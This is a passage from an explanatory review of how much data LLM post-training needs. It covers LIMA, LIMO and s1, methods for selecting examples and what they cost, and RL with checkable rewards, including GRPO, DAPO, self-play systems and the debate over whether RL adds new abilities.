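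Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, post-training needs little data.

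Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model supported the idea. ChatGPT graded the model's replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and filtering the training answers for quality raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as many examples from the same filtered source made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues needed fewer human-made examples, but put much more care into each one. They acknowledge that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up, and that LIMA is less reliable than commercial chatbots.

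### LIMO and s1

Two papers extended the idea to mathematical reasoning in early 2025. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. The table gives their results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students, and on MATH500, a broader set of competition problems.

| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
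| Examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Pool of problems | tens of millions | 59,029 |
| Source of the solutions | people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1 | a Gemini model |
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| MATH500 | 94.8% | 92.6% |

The s1 team also made its model reason for longer. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, software suppressed the end marker and added the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score to 56.7%. Newer models score much higher, but these were striking results for under an hour of training.

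Ye and colleagues measured the starting model at 16.5% on AIME, while Muennighoff and colleagues list the same model at 26.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so that gap is three problems, and small differences between AIME scores mean little.

LIMO first removed problems that a small Qwen model could solve in a few attempts, then those that the best reasoning models solved too often. s1 collected a Gemini solution for every question, then removed faulty items and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. It then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions, until it had 1,000. Only 53.6% of the answers in this final set were correct, which fits the finding by Guha and colleagues that filtering out wrong answers brought no significant benefit.

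The s1 team then tested other ways of choosing from the same pool:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Careful selection clearly helped, but training on the full pool worked about as well as training on the chosen thousand examples. The smaller set saved computing power, taking 7 chip-hours to train on instead of 394. So s1 supports the claim that fewer examples can work nearly as well, which is weaker than the claim that "less is more".

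LIMO is a better case for the stronger claim. Ye and colleagues found that the same Qwen model scored 50.2% on AIME when trained on 114,000 examples from an early version of OpenThoughts, but only 6.5% when trained on 100,000 from NuminaMath. The sets also differed in who wrote the solutions, which can affect scores a great deal. When the team kept the same 500 problems and changed only the quality of the solutions, AIME scores varied by about 15 points.

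Training on more examples can still produce a better model when the solutions are good. DeepSeek trained its own 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples, and it reached 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that score.

### When more examples keep helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with objective scores. They did the work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if more data improves models. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on sets that grew from 100 to as many as 10,000 examples, covering school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and questions that require combining several facts.

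Scores kept rising, and the researchers fitted them with P ∝ D^(1/b), where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant for each model and task. If *b* were 5, doubling the examples would raise a score of 40 by 15%, to 46. Doubling the score would take 2⁵, or 32, times as many examples. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, but the researchers saw no early plateau like LIMA's over the range they tested.

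They also had GPT-4o check each of the models' wrong answers for formatting and reasoning errors. A hundred training examples were enough to fix most of the formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500 mathematics problems.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how Zhou and colleagues measured success. They trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' replies, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time. Judges can prefer a reply for its style even when its answer is wrong, so a preference test may miss the abilities that need more data.

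### Why a few examples are sometimes enough

The two sets of results are compatible if a few examples are enough only when the model already has the skill. Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained two Qwen models of the same size on the same 817 examples, and the older model scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one. The newer model had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code.

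Most of the data is used in that earlier training. According to Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 was pretrained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical text, about twice as much as all the text used to pretrain Llama 2. The Qwen model behind LIMO and s1 had also been through its developer's own post-training, as "Instruct" in its name indicates. The 817 examples were the last step in a long process, so their number is a poor measure of how much data the whole process needed.

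*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a way to make the argument precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The model's weights don't count toward that length, but any training examples, added parameters or prompts do. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to get strong results from an existing model.

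Base models often needed much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes, to reach their best scores. After post-training, far shorter programs were enough to reach the same scores. This is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since pretraining makes the skill available but bringing it out fully can still take a lot of data. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program, just as LIMO's count of 817 examples leaves out the search through tens of millions of problems.

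*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) mathematically analyses a simple classifier trained on labelled examples after a filter has removed some of them. Keeping only hard examples works best when data is plentiful and the labels are accurate, but keeping everything is better when data is scarce or the labels are unreliable.

They apply this to AIME, arguing that a strong model needs only a few hard examples to solve the typical problem but many more to solve the hardest ones. They cite another team's results, in which scores on the hardest problems rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. A set of 114,000 examples gave only 47.9%, so the source of the examples mattered as well as the number.

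The theory applies fairly loosely to these results. In the theory, accuracy depends on the source of the labels, which Dohmatob and colleagues equate with the model being trained. But Gemini generated the solutions for s1, and other models generated many of LIMO's. To support the claim that less is more, Dohmatob and colleagues also compare s1's score with the added "Wait" to a score without it. Without "Wait", training on s1's 1,000 examples gave slightly worse results than training on the full pool.

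### What selection methods calculate

A developer with a large pool of examples needs a rule for ranking them. Most methods use one of four measures, or a combination of them.

Developers can select examples by quality, using a model to grade each one and keeping those with the highest grades. Luo and colleagues report that AlpaGasus used this method to match the performance of training on the full dataset with only 17% of the data. The result depends on the grading model, which may give higher grades to long or polished answers.

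**Difficulty for the model in training.** The simplest measure of difficulty is the model's loss on the answer, often expressed as perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Another measure, called IFD, divides the loss on the answer when the model is given the question by the loss when it isn't. If those losses are 1.8 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.9, so the question hardly helped the model predict the answer, and the example counts as hard. Developers can also discard problems the model already solves, and they do something similar when choosing tasks for RL. Li and colleagues stress that difficulty depends on the model, since the same problem can be impossible for one, useful for another and trivial for a third.

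Some methods choose training examples by their **closeness to a target**, which is a set of a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the task the model should improve at. The best-known method is LESS, which *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) explains and tests. The gradient *g* of an example is the direction in which its loss rises fastest as the parameters change, so training takes a small step of size η in the opposite direction. A step on candidate *z* changes the loss on target *q* by about −η × *g*(*q*) · *g*(*z*). If the two gradients point the same way, training on the candidate should help with the target. LESS compares the direction of the target's gradient with that of the update the candidate would cause, and averages the result over several points in a trial training run. To save space, it calculates gradients for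 only a small set of added parameters and compresses those gradients.

A cheaper method, RDS+, compares the numbers inside the model after it reads each example, and needs no gradients.

Developers can select for diversity by using software to group similar examples into clusters, then taking some from each. The resulting set should represent the whole pool, including the less common kinds of request.

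### Choosing three examples out of ten

Suppose the developer has ten spreadsheet examples and can train on only three. The scores and groups below are invented.

| Example | Group | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make VLOOKUP match exactly | Lookups | 9.6 |
| 2. Fix a range with dollar signs | Lookups | 9.4 |
| 3. Look up a price on another sheet | Lookups | 9.2 |
| 4. Look up a misspelled name | Lookups | 8.9 |
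| 5. Find the right tax band | Lookups | 8.5 |
| 6. Chart monthly sales | Charts | 8.3 |
| 7. Correct the labels on an axis | Charts | 7.4 |
| 8. Remove duplicate customers | Cleaning | 7.9 |
| 9. Split full names into two columns | Cleaning | 7.0 |
| 10. Convert text to dates | Cleaning | 6.8 |

Choosing by quality gives examples 1, 2 and 3, which have an average score of 9.4 but are all about lookups. Choosing for diversity, by taking one example at random from each group, might give 4, 7 and 9, with an average of about 7.8.

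The developer can also measure how well each choice covers the pool, which is 50% lookups, 20% charts and 30% cleaning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the pool's shares, *P*, with those of the chosen set, *Q*, and is zero when they are identical. It equals ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*‖*M*) is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*M*) over the groups. The divergence is 0.22 for the quality choice and 0.017 for the diverse one, so the diverse set is far more representative.

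A compromise is to take the best example from each group (1, 6 and 8), for an average score of 8.6. But if the model's users only ask about lookups, the first choice is better. A formula can't determine the best choice unless it accounts for the model's intended use.

### Comparisons with random choice

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares nine ways of choosing examples, including random choice, from pools of up to 5.8 million. In the main experiment, the researchers chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. The table shows average scores for some of the methods.

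| Method | Chosen from 200,000 | Chosen from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Both difficulty measures did worse than random selection, and even worse with a larger pool. A larger pool contains more strange and faulty text, which often scores high on surprise, so ranking by surprise probably selects it.

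RDS+ improved with a larger pool. When Ivison and colleagues used it to choose one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, the model trained on that set scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random choice, 49.5 for a mixture people had put together and 50.8 for the entire pool. But RDS+ had an advantage, because it chose examples using sample questions that resembled those on the tests. When it used real users' conversations from WildChat instead, the score was 47.8, barely above balanced random choice.

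Another substitute target, a set of hard chatbot questions called Arena Hard, worked well on that pool, scoring 50.4. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that a good target set generalises to unseen tasks. But on a newer pool, with Llama 3.1, Arena Hard scored only 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. Selecting examples with the wrong target can therefore be considerably worse than using no target.

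Nayak and colleagues also found that the results of selection depended on the circumstances. They selected 500 to 10,000 examples for five tasks. LESS, combined with a method that picks for each target example in turn, did best on three tasks, mostly when few examples were selected. Random choice caught up with many methods as the number of examples grew. With a different pool, methods that need less computation matched or beat LESS, and in some cases even the best selection failed to improve on a model with no further training.

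*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), the newest comparison, examines why random choice does so well. The researchers tested five difficulty scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random choice was usually competitive and often best. It also had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the full data in every case. Across methods, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove poor coverage caused the lower accuracy.

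They then divided the pool into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, and took one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice sets, this was about as good as random choice, which already covers a uniform pool well. They expected a bigger advantage on a varied pool, so they tested the method on 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection, which mixes many subjects. The table shows the results with 5% and 25% of those examples.

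| Test | All 50,000 | Random 5% | Clusters 5% | Random 25% | Clusters 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.2 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 45.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

The knowledge and reasoning scores hardly depend on the selection method. In programming, choosing examples by cluster did worse than choosing them at random with 5% of the data and better with 25%, but neither method came close to training on the full set. Choosing only the most difficult examples could do much worse than random choice. The 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave a score of 11.5 on the reasoning puzzles, compared with 47.4 for a random 500.

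This seems to contradict LIMO, where harder problems helped. The results probably differ because LIMO's problems were all mathematics and had carefully checked solutions, so the hard ones really were hard. In a mixed pool, an example may seem difficult only because it is bad.

Some of the gain from training on a chosen subset can come simply from using less data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that chosen subsets of 10% beat the full pool, and *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports a gain of 4.89 points over a noisy pool. But in *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), a random subset also beat its full pool, by 51.4 to 47.5 on questions in several languages, even though random examples are no better on average than the rest. LESS, a selection method, scored 62.6 on the same test, and its lead over the random subset is better evidence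 for selection than a lead over the full pool.

Training on less data doesn't always help. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random subsets of Alpaca's data always did worse than the full set. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that selection was only slightly better than random choice when the pool of examples and the target data came from the same source. Selection helps most when the pool is large, mixed and partly irrelevant.

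### What selection costs

Scoring a pool also takes computing power, which can be easy to overlook when only a few examples are selected. Ivison and colleagues count about 2*N* operations for a model with *N* parameters to read a token, a third of the usual 6*N* for training. They train for two passes, so training takes 12*N* operations per token. Reading the pool once for RDS+ therefore takes a sixth as much computation as training on all of it. The table assumes that examples have the same average length and that the same model does both jobs.

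| Examples chosen from 5.8 million | Training alone, as a share of training on everything | Selection and training together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| 326,000 | 5.6% | 22.3% |
| 1 million | 17.2% | 33.9% |

Selecting 10,000 examples with RDS+ takes almost a hundred times as much computing power as training on them. A developer could instead use that computing power to train on far more random examples. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was worth the extra computing power only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. They also found that a smaller model could score the examples well, which would lower that threshold.

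LESS needs much more computing power. It computed gradients for the whole pool three times, at roughly 18*N* per token, which is about one and a half times the computation needed to train on everything. *Let the Target Select for Itself* describes a method that uses 69% less computing power for selection than LESS, with similar scores in the comparison above. Most of the difficulty measures that Pandia and colleagues tested have the same problem as LESS, since they require training on the full pool first. Such methods make sense only if the developer will reuse the scores or cares more about the final model than about saving computing power.

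Selection can also waste data that was expensive to make. The s1 team used the length of each Gemini solution as a sign of difficulty, so it needed solutions to all 59,000 questions before it could choose 1,000. That is affordable when a model writes the solutions. If people had written them at $100 each, the full set would have cost $5.9 million, and only $100,000 of that would have gone to the 1,000 the team kept. Ye and colleagues chose their problems before gathering solutions, which is the sensible order when solutions are expensive.

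### Skills missing from the pool

Selection can raise the average quality of a training set when good examples are mixed with bad ones, but it can't add a skill that no example in the pool demonstrates. None of the ten spreadsheet examples shows how to build a pivot table, so choosing the best three won't supply one that does. Luo and colleagues also note that selection depends on good source data.

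It can even make coverage worse. Choosing the three best spreadsheet examples removed charts and data cleaning altogether, although the pool had both.

LIMA shows how a developer can fix a gap in the training data with a few targeted examples. None of the original 1,000 examples was a conversation with more than one exchange, and the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues wrote ten conversations and adapted another twenty from Stack Exchange comments. Adding these 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%.

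## Training on tasks whose answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a prompt and a way to check the result, because the model learns from its own attempts. In mathematics and programming, where good checks already exist, this has removed much of the need for human-written solutions. RL still requires tasks of suitable difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails.

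*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each item is a question with its correct answer. Software extracts the final answer from each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other results that software can score, such as the share of tests a program passes, whether a proof is valid, and how well a plan works in a simulator.

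Before this, improving a model's reasoning often meant paying people to write or mark each step of a solution. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (Hao, Xu et al., 2025) describes this as prohibitively expensive at scale, and traces a shift towards models learning by trial and error, with their attempts checked externally.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes one such system in detail. The team collected about 17,000 mathematics problems from the web and competition sites, each with a single whole number as its answer. The model attempts each problem 16 times, so one pass over the collection produces about 272,000 attempts, with long reasoning that nobody had to write. This training raised the score of a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024. The s1 team reached the same score with only 1,000 examples, but they included solutions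 from a Gemini model, which DAPO did not need.

### How the model learns from a group of attempts

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For example, if the task is to fix the broken lookup formula, a script tests each proposed formula against the correct prices.

1. The model makes eight attempts. Two pass the test and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0.
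2. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
3. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
4. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.
5. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

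The advantages depend only on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or failure has a large effect. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task even though the developer has paid for the computing.

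Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrects, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. The method relies on averaging over many attempts to correct for this.

### Why tasks wear out

A task is therefore useful only if the model's pass rate, *p*, falls within a certain range. The chance that *n* attempts include at least one success and one failure is 1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives the average number of attempts needed to get both as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1.

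| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts | Chance in 64 attempts | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 50 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 3 |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 50 |

The pass-rate limits that developers use in practice fit this arithmetic. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A pass rate of zero may mean the task is impossible. To rule that out, a second person has to solve it without seeing the answer.

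This can exclude much of a collection. In the earlier example of 4,000 spreadsheet prompts, supervised fine-tuning could use good answers to almost 3,200 of them, but with RL the model could learn only from the 1,200 it got right half the time.

The share of useful problems also changes during training. In the DAPO experiments, the model solved a growing share of problems on every attempt, so it learned less from each batch. The team addressed this with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems until the batch is filled with ones the model solved on some attempts but not all. This raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single change made to the baseline.

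Dynamic sampling spends computing power to find the useful tasks that remain, but it doesn't create new ones. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports that while training a model to judge image quality, the team found that in 15.75% of groups, every attempt received the same reward. Resampling replaced all of these groups but required 1.87 times as many attempts and lengthened training by about 40%, so the team went back to ordinary GRPO. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about 75 steps.

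Dynamic sampling also changes what the model learns from hard tasks. Most failures on a hard task occur in groups where every attempt failed, and these have no effect on training. Once dynamic sampling removes those groups, every remaining failure is in a group with at least one success, so it has a negative advantage. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that this strengthens the push away from failures much more than the push towards rare successes, so the model learns what to avoid faster than it learns what works.

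Tasks can stay useful through long training. Olmo 3's scores were still rising after another 21 days of RL on the same prompts. Some tasks that the model always fails at first also become useful later, because practice on easier ones raises their pass rate above zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a spread of difficulties for this reason, including some tasks that the model can't yet do. But a collection that suits one model may be mostly too easy for its successor. A company with the strongest model has to keep finding harder tasks, which fewer people can write.

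### Models that set their own tasks

If a model could write its own tasks and adjust their difficulty as it improved, it would never run out of tasks to train on. Two systems from 2025 tried this in different ways.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. The model might write a function that looks up a product's price, with a price list and a product name as input. Python runs the function on that input and records the output. The puzzle then hides one part, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the function from examples. If the model writes the function, Python tests it on examples the model hasn't seen.

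Software filters the puzzles by rejecting programs that crash, use certain risky modules, or give different outputs when run twice. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is one minus its own success rate at solving it, so harder puzzles get a higher reward, but puzzles it always or never solves get none.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model on mathematics. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, even if it is wrong. The Challenger earns the highest reward when half of the answers match the label, and it earns less if its problems resemble each other. The Solver then trains on the problems where three to seven of the ten answers matched the label.

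| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Puzzles about Python programs | Mathematics problems |
| Source of the right answer | Running the program | Majority vote of ten answers |
| Model in the main example | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Qwen3 base, 4 billion parameters |
| Reported gain | 10.2 points, averaged over code and mathematics | 6.49 points in mathematics |
| Main weakness | Covers only what a predictable program can express | Labels become less accurate as problems get harder |

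Absolute Zero's puzzles raised the coding model's average score from 40.2 to 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. This is impressive for a system that began with one trivial program, but the average favours models that are good at both coding and mathematics. Absolute Zero scored 39.1 in mathematics, while three models trained on human-made mathematics problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8. When training started from a Llama model, human-made problems gave a larger overall gain than Absolute Zero, 4.5 points against 3.2.

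R-Zero's problems were nearly as useful as human-labelled ones. Across seven mathematics tests, a model trained on R-Zero's problems averaged 49.9, one trained on a human-labelled collection averaged 50.6, and one trained on both averaged 51.0. Training on R-Zero's problems first and the human-labelled collection afterwards worked better still. R-Zero's problems therefore seem to complement human data more than they replace it.

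But R-Zero's improvement didn't last. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with two other models judging the labels. This model's averages differ slightly between the paper's experiments.

| Round | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
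| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

A majority vote is a poor way to check answers to problems at the edge of the model's ability, which are the problems the Challenger learns to write. If most of the ten answers share a mistake, training rewards the mistake and penalises any correct answers.

Wrong labels probably don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model got worse after the first round, when about 70% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model loses variety when it trains only on its own output.

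Newer systems delay the decline without preventing it. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels, measured against answers that people had verified, fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. Giving the system a memory of the solver's past errors raised the fifth-round figure to 72%. With this memory, the mathematics score peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round, instead of 69.5% in the third, but still fell afterward.

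Self-set tasks have also spread beyond mathematics and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses them to train models that answer questions by searching for information, and reports that this matches or beats training on curated questions.

Li and colleagues argue that self-play moves human curation into the check rather than eliminating it. Absolute Zero is a good example. Its model needed no human-written puzzles, but it relied on Python, which people had spent decades making reliable, and on the researchers' rules about which programs to allow. Building a check once takes much less work than labelling every item, especially when the check already exists. R-Zero avoids that work by using the model's own answers as the check, but this makes its labels less reliable.

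The "zero" in both names refers only to the RL tasks. The Qwen models that both systems started from had already been trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of human-written mathematics and code. Neither system would practise reconciling two price lists on its own. A developer who wanted that skill would have to describe the work and build a way to check whether it had been done well.

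### Does the training add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

RL can reinforce only what the model does in its own attempts, so it may just make the model do more consistently what it could already do occasionally. If so, new skills would still have to come from human text, demonstrations or a stronger teacher.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

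An invented example shows how a model can get better by one measure and worse by the other:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Pass rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average score with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Share of problems solved with 256 attempts | almost 100% | 50% |

Most groups of eight attempts at problem B would contain no success, so it would rarely contribute to training. But the updates from problem A change parameters that the model uses for both problems. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their own training run. The one-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the 256-attempt score fell.

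The limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability may contribute to the loss of variety. In *DAPO*'s example, a 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. The limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. The DAPO team loosened the upper limit to counter this, but Yue and colleagues found that the base model eventually overtook DAPO's model too.

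With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, although the hand-checked samples were small.

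With distillation, by contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. This would be expected if a teacher model can show a student something the student would never have tried.

The main reply is that earlier researchers stopped training too soon. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks and took steps to keep the model's answers varied. Their model beat its base across many values of *k*, including on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language* (2025), a blog post about the work, describes one of these tasks, BoxNet, which wasn't in the training data and which the trained model solved almost perfectly.

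*ProRL Summary*, another blog post, argues that other studies missed this because they concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, in which the models had already been trained heavily, and ended RL before the model had explored enough. This explanation is plausible, since Yue and colleagues mostly studied mathematics and code, and they too suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might change the result.

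Longer training also has limits. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed. NVIDIA's remedy is to make more attempts at each prompt, so that rare successes are more likely to appear. It reports that with this change, the share of prompts that passed the dynamic-sampling filter rose from 41% to 62%.

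Research in 2026 has shifted towards the conditions under which RL extends a model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard RL cannot learn from a problem when every attempt fails, but argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can provide the help the model needs. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts newly solved and forgotten problems separately, using 256 attempts per problem. This is a better test than pass@*k* alone, because a model's overall score could stay the same if it gained ten problems and lost ten others.

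Li and colleagues point out that the studies claiming new abilities each change something different, such as the length of training, the use of outside solutions, or the definition of success. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to from the titles. RL on a fixed set of familiar problems mostly makes existing abilities reliable. With longer training and varied tasks, it can probably also produce new abilities by combining skills the model has already learned. The experiments used fairly small models, so they don't show how large either effect is in the strongest ones.

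Reliability is valuable in any case, because an office worker who asks for a formula won't read 256 replies to find the one that works. But if RL needs a series of increasingly difficult tasks to teach a model new abilities, someone has to supply tasks that suit the model being trained.

### What checking has allowed in mathematics

Mathematics has the best checks of any subject, and its results in 2026 show how far a model can go with them. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. A computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.

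In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that a proof checker is meant to catch. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the papers have proof code that a computer can check.

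These results depend on a proof checker, which tests each step by fixed rules and needs no reference answer. DAPO's check compares an answer with a reference, so it works only if somebody already knows the answer and can't be used on open problems. With a proof checker, people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to know how to prove it. Where proofs can be checked this way, human knowledge of the answers no longer limits the supply of useful tasks.

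The results don't settle whether training gives models new abilities. OpenAI hasn't published the full training data for its models, and running thousands of agents in parallel is similar to giving a model many attempts, which is how Yue and colleagues found base models to be so strong. A reliable checker makes such a search worthwhile because it can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failures. The success could come as much from the search as from what the model learned in training.

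Few other subjects have a comparable way to check answers. A program can check that a lookup formula returns the listed prices, but there is no formal rule for judging whether a quote is persuasive or a diagnosis is sensible. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero, too, would be hard to apply to writing or conversation.

### When the check is wrong

A check can reject good attempts or accept bad ones. Software that compares text often rejects correct answers because they can be written in several forms. For example, it might reject "1/2" when the stored answer is "0.5". The DAPO team reduced this risk by having a model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (*a* + √*b*)/*c*, the new question asked for *a* + *b* + *c*.

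Length limits cause another kind of false rejection. The DAPO system originally penalised any attempt that exceeded the limit, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Ignoring those attempts raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 without any new data.

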